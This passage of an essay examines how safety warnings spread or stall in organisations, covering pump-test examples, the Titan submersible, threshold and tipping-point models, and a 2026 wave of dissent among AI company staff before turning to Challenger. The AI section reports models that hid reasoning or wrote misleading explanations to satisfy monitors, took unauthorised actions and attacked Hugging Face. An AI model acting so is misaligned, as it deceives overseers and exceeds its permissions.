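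But mentioning the fact may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion in which the speakers shared every fact. Most readers still missed the best candidate because they interpreted the new facts to fit their first preference. So if the engineer's colleagues have already decided that the pump is ready, they may hear about its restarts and conclude that the restarts don't matter.

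The person running a meeting can help keep a fact in the discussion when only one member knew it at first. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose, with some details known to all three and others to only one. Team leaders repeated more case information than other members did. As the discussion went on, they also steadily increased the rate at which they repeated details that only one person had known.

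A later study by the same team only partly supports the idea that leaders should do more of this. That study, also titled *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), found that teams diagnosed patients more accurately when they brought out more of the details that only one member had. Repeating details, whether everyone or only one member had known them, affected bias in the diagnoses but not their accuracy. Getting a detail that only one member knows mentioned at all seems to matter more than repeating it, and hospital teams often fail to use such details. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), the members of 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student, watched different versions of a patient interview. The teams gave wrong diagnoses more often when the crucial details appeared in only one version.

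A chair could act on these findings by asking each person what they have seen that the others might not have, before anyone says whether to accept the test. This works only if the technician from the night shift is at the meeting and the engineer thinks an odd restart is worth mentioning.

### When a colleague takes up the point

Of Stasser and Titus's 38 groups with partial information, seven chose the best candidate. Each of those seven had at least two members who already preferred him, so a lone supporter never persuaded a group to choose him. Seven groups is a small number, but the result fits Asch's finding about the value of a single ally.

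A colleague can become that ally through amplification, which means repeating someone's point in public and crediting them for it. Bain, Kreps and colleagues ran three studies of amplification with more than 2,760 participants in the United States. People rated an idea more highly when a colleague had amplified it, and they gave higher status to both the person who had the idea and the amplifier. RealKM's *Why amplifying colleagues’ voices at work benefits us all* quotes a passage from the research saying that amplifiers gained more status than people who stayed quiet, promoted their own ideas or suggested new ones.

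This is encouraging for someone whose manager might ignore her warning because of her rank. Mendoza College of Business, where one of the researchers worked, presents amplification as a remedy for that problem. But a higher rating doesn't make an idea better, and amplification would presumably help a mistaken warning too. Amplifying a warning may also be riskier than amplifying an ordinary suggestion. If a colleague backs the engineer in front of the test lead, he embarrasses the test lead by supporting criticism of their work, so he can't count on gaining status with them.

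Giving credit also helps the listener judge the evidence. If the colleague says, "The software may have missed some stoppages," the test lead may think two people have found the problem separately. If he says, "She found restarts in the log, and I think we should look into it," the test lead knows the evidence comes from one engineer and one log. If he adds that he has checked another log and found the same thing, he gives the test lead a second piece of evidence as well as amplifying her point.

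In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno show how colleagues can keep an idea going over a much longer period. They followed a healthcare team with members from several professions for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that people put to those with more authority. Most were rejected at the time, but 49 of the seemingly rejected ideas were eventually put into practice. That is 24% of all the ideas and less than half of the rejected ones.

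Team members helped these ideas along in five ways:

- Amplifying: they repeated the idea later, or to other people, and said whose it was.
- Developing: they asked questions about it and helped to make it clearer.
- Legitimising: they vouched for it or explained why it deserved attention.
- Exemplifying: they showed with an example or some early evidence that it could work.
- Issue-raising: they pointed out its weaknesses so that the team could deal with them.

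Only amplifying simply repeats the warning. The other tactics can give a listener something new. A colleague who films the pump for an afternoon and compares the film with the log gives the test lead a much better reason to change his mind than one who spends the afternoon telling people that the engineer is right. Even issue-raising, which sounds hostile, can help the engineer. If someone points out that a power cut could also cause restarts, she can check the power records before the test lead uses it to dismiss her.

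The study followed a single team whose members chose which ideas to support. They may have picked the best ones, which might have succeeded anyway. The study also covered ideas in general, many of which could wait. An idea for running a clinic better is still useful a year later, but a warning about a pump is of little use to the customer once the pump has failed.

### The cost of objecting again

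The way a manager rejects a warning can affect whether the employee ever raises another concern. King, Ryan and Van Dyne (2019), in *Voice resilience*, found that people whose suggestions were turned down sensitively felt safer speaking up and were more willing to do it again. This fits with the recordings in which aircrews voiced fewer concerns after a poor response to earlier ones. But even a sensitive rejection can be wrong, and an employee who goes away feeling respected may be less inclined to press a warning that should have been reconsidered.

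Repeating a warning also has drawbacks, because people respond less to a source that has often been wrong. This is known as false-alarm fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants' response rates roughly matched these percentages, so when only 25% of alarms were genuine, they ignored about 75% of them.

Responding to alarms only as often as they are genuine is usually a poor policy. If each alarm has a 25% chance of being genuine and missing a genuine one costs $1 million, ignoring an alarm costs $250,000 on average. People should therefore check every alarm if a check costs $50,000, and none if it costs $300,000. Checking a quarter of them is worse in both cases, unless something distinguishes one alarm from another.

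When a warning comes from a person, listeners can also draw conclusions about that person. Suppose the test lead thinks there is a 20% chance that the engineer is an alarmist, who objects to 30% of safe plans, and an 80% chance that she is a careful reviewer, who objects to 6% of them. An alarmist is five times as likely to object to a safe plan. So if the engineer objects to a plan that turns out to be safe, the odds that she is an alarmist rise fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4, or a probability of 56%. A second false alarm raises the probability to 86%.

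Each safe plan she accepts cuts the odds that she is an alarmist by about a quarter, because an alarmist accepts 70% of safe plans and a careful reviewer accepts 94%. Five or six acceptances make up for one false alarm. But the test lead probably doesn't remember them, because nothing happened. If he remembers only her objections, he will come to see even a careful reviewer as the person who always objects. She can make this less likely by saying so when a plan looks fine to her.

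Repeating a warning that proves wrong can make one mistake look like several. If the engineer objects three times to one pump and the pump proves sound, a test lead who counts three mistakes instead of one will put the chance that she is an alarmist at 97%. The repetition may also have made her view seem more widely held at the time. She can avoid some of this by bringing something new each time, such as another log, a colleague who has checked it or a cheaper way of running the test. If she has nothing new, it may be better to take the warning to someone who hasn't heard it.

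### The warnings about Titan

People inside and outside OceanGate, the company that built the submersible Titan, warned about the vessel over several years. OceanGate, run by Stockton Rush, used it to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In June 2023 it imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard announced the results of the official inquiry in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). Jason Neubauer, who chaired the inquiry, said the deaths were preventable, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*.

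David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, took his concerns directly to Rush. His January 2018 inspection report set them out, criticising among other things the lack of proper testing of the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate dismissed him and later sued him. He told the inquiry's public hearing that it was "inevitable" that something would happen (Michigan Public, 2025).

In March 2018, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry and deep-sea exploration signed a letter to Rush. They warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urged him to have Titan tested under the supervision of an independent body that certifies vessels. Rush received the letter, but Titan was never certified. Rob McCallum, a specialist in deep-sea expeditions, also pressed him by email around the same time. Rush was warned repeatedly about the danger, according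 to the summary of the inquiry's account in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025).

These warnings failed even though they reached Rush, who was in charge. At least one was independent of the others, because Lochridge had inspected the vessel himself. Most of the people who signed the letter had not, so their number showed that people with long experience of submersibles agreed on the need for an independent check, not that dozens of people had each found a fault. Rush didn't have to believe that the vessel was unsafe to see the value of checking it, and the same was true of NASA's managers after the foam strike on Columbia.

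In emails to McCallum that BBC News published in 2023, Rush complained that people in the industry used safety arguments to stop innovation. If that explained all their objections, they would have objected whether or not Titan was safe, and he would have learned little more from forty objections than from one. He also said that he had far too often heard baseless claims that he would kill someone, and he had come to treat the repetition as a reason to dismiss the warning.

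Titan then reached the Titanic and returned safely on a number of dives in 2021 and 2022. The critics had not predicted that it would fail on any particular dive, so these returns did not show that their warnings were false alarms, though they could have looked that way. A 5% risk of death on each trip is enormous, yet a vessel with a 5% chance of imploding on each dive has a 60% chance of surviving ten in a row. Ten safe returns would therefore be only weak evidence against someone who thought the risk was that high.

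Amplifying a warning requires a second person who is willing to speak, and Lochridge's dismissal from OceanGate showed his colleagues what might happen to them if they took up his. DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025) says the inquiry found that the company had intimidated employees who raised concerns, and describes the lawsuit against a whistleblower as part of that intimidation. According to PortNews, the inquiry also found a toxic workplace culture that suppressed safety concerns.

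It also separated people who had different parts of the evidence. As Titan surfaced from a dive in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang. On later dives, its sensors recorded a change in how the hull behaved. PortNews reports that the inquiry found a failure to investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives. By the time of the bang, Lochridge had been gone for more than four years, and most outside critics didn't have the sensor data. OceanGate had both the data and the earlier warnings, so it was in the best position to connect them.

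After finding a crack in the hull Lochridge had inspected, OceanGate replaced it, and the replacement was the hull that imploded. The disaster therefore doesn't prove that he was right about every fault in his report. His objection to the lack of independent testing was a better warning because it applied to the new hull as well.

Lochridge did repeat his warning to an agency Rush could not overrule. In 2018 he complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which also handled whistleblower retaliation complaints. While OSHA was handling the complaint, Lochridge was also fighting a lawsuit from OceanGate. He settled with the company before the end of the year and dropped the complaint. The inquiry later concluded that OSHA's slow handling of it was a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

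## How private doubts become a collective position

More than three dozen people signed the 2018 letter to OceanGate, so each of them knew that others shared the worry. Staff who doubt a plan inside a company usually have no such list. If six of the eight people at a pump review doubt the endurance test but none says so, each of the six may conclude that nobody else has doubts.

### Doubts that nobody can see

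Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which many people privately doubt something and each believes that the others do not. Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a board whose members were going along with something unlawful that almost none of them supported. One member eventually said she was uncomfortable, and several others quickly agreed. Her admission also started a quarrel from which the group never recovered.

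The same article describes research by James Westphal and Michael Bednar, who surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies. They concluded that pluralistic ignorance is one reason boards persist with poor strategies. Outside directors don't work for the chief executive and can vote to remove him, so fear of the boss is unlikely to explain all their silence.

People can also hide a doubt by claiming the opposite. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, meaning that a person expresses a preference they don't privately hold. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he argued that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Support for a government can therefore seem unshakeable, then collapse when a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Kuran told Persuasion that only weeks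 before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution.

Suppose six of the eight people at a pump review privately have doubts. A colleague who says "looks fine to me" against his own judgment misleads the others more than one who says nothing. The test lead could find out what people think with a secret ballot, but unless he announces the result, each of the six will still think she is the only one with doubts.

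Kuran's theory is hard to check afterwards, because people who join a winning side have a reason to say they agreed with it all along. Some of them may believe it, since the students in Fischhoff's research overestimated what they would have foreseen. Evidence of hidden doubt is much stronger if someone collected it before the change.

### Who speaks first, and who speaks second

An employee who hides a doubt may be willing to voice it once enough others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, she thinks she begins to have more to gain than to lose by acting. His main example was a riot, in which each new rioter lowers everyone else's chance of arrest. He meant the model to cover any choice between two options where what a person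 stands to gain or lose depends on how many others choose the same, such as whether to go on strike or walk out of a boring lecture.

An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues who must speak up before she will. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first speaks unprompted, the second joins because one person has spoken, and the third joins because two have. Eventually all 100 speak.

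If the employee with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first employee speaks and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of dissenters falls from 100 to one. Someone who saw only the outcomes would think that the first company was full of people inclined to dissent and the second had only one. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

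He also gave a general rule. Let *r* be the share of people who have spoken by a given round, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. Then

*r* in the next round = *F*(*r*)

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied the rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are, is 12, about four people end up speaking. If it is 13, practically everyone does. The two groups are equally cautious on average, but the second has slightly more people with very low thresholds, and they keep the process going. So a survey of average concern in a company may be a poor guide to how many employees will speak up.

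Losing one person can matter as much. If the first employee in Granovetter's line resigns or is dismissed, the other 99 stay silent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone would act once one other person did, but nobody will go first. Asch's experiments suggest that many people need only one ally, but a company full of such people could still stay silent for the same reason.

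An organiser can get round these gaps by collecting conditional signatures. Each employee privately tells the organiser how many others must sign before she will, and the organiser publishes nothing until the list is long enough for everyone on it. In the altered group of 100, the organiser could publish all the names together, because the most cautious person needs 99 others and would have them. Everyone would have to trust the organiser to keep the list secret until it was published.

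Granovetter's model may also exaggerate how fragile these chains are, because it assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and never deviate from them. Macy and Evtushenko instead made joining a matter of probability. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who has seen one person speak has a 45% chance of joining in anyway. The altered group contains two such people, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of them joins at the first opportunity. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. Groups with no natural first speaker could also produce one by chance, which they call spontaneous instigation. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

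These results come from mathematics and simulations. Nobody can observe an employee's threshold directly, and once she has spoken, an observer knows only that enough people had already spoken to meet it. Almost any outbreak of dissent is therefore easy to describe afterwards as a threshold cascade.

### Teams with few links

Granovetter's 100 people can all see one another, whereas employees mostly see the people they work with. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) examines how this affects complex contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour only after several of their contacts have. News is usually a simple contagion, because people need to hear it from only one contact.

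Repeated exposure to one source is different from exposure to several sources. If a child with a cold has a 20% chance of infecting her father each day, he has a 67% chance of catching it within five days (1 − 0.8⁵), even if he meets no other infected person. A complex contagion requires exposure to several sources, so meeting the same person every day isn't enough. The difference may be less sharp in practice, since the students in Weaver and colleagues' experiments partly treated one person's repeated comments as if several people had made them.

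Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might accept a claim or join an action only after several others have, and all four could apply to safety dissent. Joining a protest is less risky when others have joined. A surprising claim is more believable when several people make it. An action seems more legitimate when friends take part, and strong feelings spread more easily in a gathering than between two people.

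Suppose a safety team and a product team have ten members each, and one friendship links them. One friend can tell the other about the software restarts over lunch. But if each member of the product team will object only after seeing two colleagues object, the friend in the product team stays quiet even when all ten members of the safety team are objecting, because he works with only one of them. If two safety engineers worked closely with the same two product engineers, those two might both object, and their teammates would then have two examples in their own team. These overlapping ties would spread objection more effectively than five friendships between separate pairs. Centola and Macy call ties of this kind a wide bridge. In their models, a long link between distant parts of a network, which is ideal for spreading news, can hold back behaviour that needs reinforcement.

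However, *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion for cases where people sometimes act without the usual reinforcement. If a product engineer occasionally objects after hearing from just one friend, a single link between distant teams can be enough to spread the objection from one to the other. Whether such links speed up the spread of dissent therefore depends on how strictly people wait for others to object first, and no study has measured that in a safety dispute.

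AI company staff told Palisade Research that teams were becoming more separate. On Centola and Macy's account, this separation would stop dissent from spreading between teams before it stopped news of people's concerns. Staff might then know about a dispute elsewhere in the company but never feel that it was theirs to join.

Close-knit groups may reinforce a warning best, but their members are also less likely to have reached it independently.

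### A tipping point near a quarter

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a committed minority must be to change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large the group was.

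Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one. Confederates made up less than 25% of five groups and between 25% and 31% of the other five.

All five smaller minorities failed to get their groups to adopt the new name. By the last round, an average of 6% of the other participants were using it, and people who had switched earlier tended to return to the old name. All five larger minorities won over most of their group. Where they made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

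The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, so the tipping point in this game was probably somewhere between, though ten groups allow only a rough estimate. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to hold everywhere, and in their model the tipping point rises if people remember more past rounds. The game also let everyone in a group meet everyone else, which rarely happens in a large company.

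Other models give very different figures. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.3% to 40% of a population. The paper's own simulations used records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school. One person always used a new name, and everyone else began with an old one but could learn both. When a group could agree on a name, its members dropped the other name with a set probability. When that probability was about a third, the lone dissenter converted the whole school in roughly 95% of runs, but when people always dropped the other name, the new name did not spread.

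A population reluctant to agree is easier for a minority to take over because the reluctance also stops people from discarding the new name whenever they meet the majority, and the dissenter never discards it. Very small and very large groups favoured the minority more than medium-sized ones did.

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) found that in many of their simulations a committed minority always won if it had enough time. It won faster when its members moved around the network. For a company, that might suggest rotating safety engineers between teams. But the model has no punishments or hierarchy, and its dissenters never give up. Real safety dissenters also have limited time, because persuading everyone after a launch is too late.

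### Agreeing on a name and accepting a danger

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) treats the value of a convention as depending mostly on how many people adopt it. Which side of a crowded pavement people walk on hardly matters, for example, as long as they all choose the same one. In Centola's game, too, players benefited from switching to the new name as soon as enough others had switched.

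In the game, each person who adopted the new name made it a slightly better choice for everyone else. But whether a pump is faulty doesn't depend on what the staff call it, and accepting that it is faulty may delay a product and cost people their bonuses. If 25% of a company's staff think a model is dangerous, the others gain nothing by agreeing unless the claim is true. A chief executive can also overrule the staff, even if 75% of them agree.

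The experiments apply better to speaking up than to changing one's beliefs. An employee who already has doubts risks less by signing a letter with 1,000 names than one with ten, so signing becomes more attractive as others sign. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory test that is a little closer to this case, because participants' own preferences gradually moved away from the existing norm while pressure to conform discouraged them from abandoning it.

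A committed minority can tip a group towards bad behaviour as well as good. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* gives internet bullying and public outbursts of racism as examples of behaviour that such a minority could make acceptable. False alarms and false reassurance could spread in the same way.

Errors can spread even among people who want only the right answer. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and engineers check it and announce their verdicts one after another. Each check is right 70% of the time. If the first two engineers both call the plan unsafe, the third should agree even if her own check found it safe, because two checks outweigh one. The same holds for everyone after her, so the later verdicts add no information about the plan. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third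 is in the same position as the first.

The first two engineers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When the first two agree, about 16% of groups (9 out of 58) follow a wrong verdict, however many people join in. If 100 engineers had each written down a verdict before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong in less than one in 10,000 cases.

### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

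The June 2024 "Right to Warn" open letter about confidentiality agreements had 13 signatories, some of them anonymous. Colleagues can see from an anonymous signature that someone else has doubts, but they don't know whom to talk to.

Staff at the major AI companies published a second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in late July 2026. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed it and that they wanted a way to slow AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 1,300 signatories in early September, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

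That is a hundred times as many names as in 2024, but it doesn't mean a hundred times as many people had doubts. The 2024 letter was about the freedom to speak, and the second about the speed of development. A company can also punish 13 people much more easily than 1,300 whose skills it needs. The signatories were a small share of all staff at companies as large as Google and Meta, though perhaps a much larger share of those who build the most advanced models. Signing a letter once is also a much weaker commitment than that of Centola's confederates, who never stopped using the new name.

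On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers made their press statements "sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he was right, some of the people with the most power were falsifying their preferences too, at least by understatement.

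The posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Ghaffary. Within days, several people who still worked at AI companies had spoken publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said he thought the risk from present models was low but feared much more capable systems that might emerge once AI began to improve itself. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Julie Steele at OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind said he was worried that AI "will kill us all".

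A New York Times article in The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote in a private group chat that Coxon's comments were "what we’ve all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The people in that chat already knew that they agreed, so they weren't in pluralistic ignorance. Coxon's posts let people outside the chat know about that agreement too. Members of such a chat may make the opposite mistake and overestimate how many colleagues agree with them, since those who disagree have little reason to join.

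Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet in public for fear of seeming extreme, but there was now "a bit of a dam break". Coxon said of his own decision that his concern had grown gradually and "eventually it kind of snapped". His account resembles Macy and Evtushenko's spontaneous instigation.

On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had started as a small informal project. It aimed to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold their companies to safety commitments. A lasting organisation could help doubters find one another before the next dispute. Staff at the companies joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, which suggests that another letter might have had less effect.

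The chief executives responded quickly. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow development alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea.

### Influence or a common cause

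This sequence looks like one of Granovetter's chains, but the people involved had lived through the same events and might have spoken out that week even if Coxon had stayed.

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nine people told The New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do. The July letter came soon after the attack became public. Coxon said that incidents like this one had increased his concern. A shared shock can therefore explain much of the rise in dissent, even if no one influenced anyone else.

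But the July attack can't be the whole explanation, because many of the doubts were older. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February that experts at several companies were giving warnings and some were resigning in protest. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the commentator Andrew Curran gives his personal impression that the mood among people he knew at AI companies began to change in June, as they saw what new models could do in internal tests.

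The timing in September is better evidence of influence. Hubinger and Marks were explicitly answering Coxon, and Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay two days before Coxon spoke. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. An ordinary researcher risks much less by agreeing after a chief scientist has said that.

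A good test would compare employees who had heard about Coxon with employees who had lived through the same incidents but hadn't. But his posts drew more than 100 million views, so almost everyone in AI knew about them. Researchers could still ask staff for dated private messages to see whether their worries came before his resignation. They could also compare the order in which people spoke with who worked with whom.

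On the available evidence, shared events and long-standing beliefs probably explain most of the doubt, and Coxon's resignation helps explain why so many people voiced it in the same few days. If Hubinger already believed what he wrote, his post deserves some weight beyond Coxon's. But the two men had worked at the same company and knew many of the same facts and arguments, so their posts aren't fully independent warnings.

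### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics explain this agreement differently. Ghaffary writes that people have often dismissed technology leaders' dire predictions as a way to advertise their products or win favourable regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to benefit his own company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

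Critics reasonably question how much a chief executive's warning is worth as evidence. If he would warn of catastrophe whether or not he believed it, because it makes his product sound powerful, then listeners can learn nothing about the danger from the warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out the gap between what the companies say and what they do.

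Marketing is a less convincing explanation for warnings from staff. Coxon left shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing and publicly accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to help sell its shares. He wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". Employees who hold shares are also arguing against their own financial interest when they call for a slowdown. Some may enjoy the attention or want to feel that their work is important, but these motives wouldn't help the company much.

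A sincere warning can still serve a company's interests. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, accepted that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned but argued that this concern benefits the company by making it seem acceptable to build AI. Sincerity also doesn't show that a warning is right, since a person can honestly believe that a sound pump is faulty.

### Why the companies carried on

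The Irish Times gives several reasons why AI companies found it hard to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and they feared that an agreement to pause together might break competition law. Chinese companies also had competitive models. Executives pointed to medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress, and some argued that researchers will need more capable AI to make later systems safe.

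Coxon and Marks both described another reason, the belief that a less responsible company would take the lead. Every company can believe this of its rivals, but they can't all be the most responsible. Even so, a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence without making the world much safer.

The companies' position resembles that of Macy and Evtushenko's frustrated group. If three companies would each slow down as soon as one other did, none of them will slow down first. Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals fits this pattern, and so does an Anthropic spokesperson's call for a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models. Conditional pledges might help, as they could with individual signatures, but each company would also need to check that the others were keeping their word. That is harder than checking whether a colleague has signed a letter, because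 a company can't easily see what its rival is training.

OpenAI had nevertheless unilaterally slowed some of its work in August, before Coxon resigned. It delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

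### The dispute in November

The argument inside the companies continued after their executives' public agreement in September. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report of 24 November 2026, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff disagreed about whether to keep the most capable new models for internal use only, and whether to keep training new ones. Some thought the companies could solve the problem of control, while others wanted training to stop.

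Their concerns were partly technical. Some of the newest internal models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, researchers are losing one of their main ways of checking what a model is doing. Nobody outside the companies can confirm the reports because the models are unreleased.

Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a blog post that presents the warnings as scaremongering. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior employees worry more. Both could be true if executives fear the technology in general but underestimate the problems with a particular model. The people who talked to Axios may also have been unusually critical of their bosses.

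After Anthropic's listing, Amodei defended his position, saying that fast development and safety didn't necessarily conflict and that Anthropic wouldn't speed up training and deployment until it had enough confidence in its models' safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). He had written in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On 22 November, Altman and Pachocki called for common limits across the industry. President Trump had called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

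Between August and November, OpenAI also paused some work and Anthropic delayed some. Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's November statement about the pauses, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports Anthropic's delay.

| When | What the company did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI slowed the release of Astra | It couldn't rule out a "critical" level of capability |
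| 28 August | OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than Astra | Not given |
| Disclosed 18 November | OpenAI temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needed more work to meet internal safety standards |
| Disclosed by 24 November | Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model | To strengthen security |

Staff pressure may have contributed to some of these decisions. Nolan writes that both companies had paused some training partly because of the concerns that led to the July letter, but also to investigate incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The companies themselves cite tests, security and safety standards. An executive who gives way to staff might still prefer to cite a test result, so these explanations don't rule out staff influence. Meeting minutes, or company plans from before the staff spoke, would be better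 evidence.

The decisions also fell short of what many dissenters wanted. Delaying one model gives its developers time to fix it, but the July signatories had asked for a way to slow the whole field. In late November the industry still had no binding agreement on common limits, and the people who wanted all new training to stop had not persuaded either company.

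## How a warning is absorbed into normal practice

An organisation can investigate a warning, record it and decide that the danger is small enough to accept. If it does this after each new warning, it may end up tolerating a danger that nobody there would have accepted at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. An organisation normalises deviance when it gradually starts to treat a departure from its safety norms as acceptable because no disaster has followed.

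### How it differs from cheating

Suppose a company requires its pumps to run for 500 hours without stopping, and a test lead reports that one pump stopped once. Reviewers find that earlier pumps with one stoppage have worked well for customers, so they allow one. The next pump stops twice and also works well, so they allow two. After a few years, the company is shipping pumps that its original rule would have rejected, although no one has broken the rules or hidden evidence.

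Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports her view that engineers as well as managers came to see the problem in a way that let flights continue despite repeated signs of danger. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, she found that nobody broke any rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

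The findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident don't entirely fit that account. NASA's rules required one of its centres to tell more senior managers about a formal restriction on launches, but the Commission found that those managers apparently never learned of it. People can sincerely believe that a danger is acceptable and still fail to report it properly.

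### Reasons to keep flying

Each shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Putty was supposed to shield the rings from hot gas, and neither Marshall nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch them.

In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, one in January 1978 and one in January 1979. The first warned that leaking gas could cause a catastrophic failure. Investigators found no reply to either memo.

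The shuttle first flew in April 1981. The table shows some of what engineers found after that, and how NASA and Thiokol responded.

| When | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | NASA's top-level review before the next flight did not mention it |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its requirement for one |
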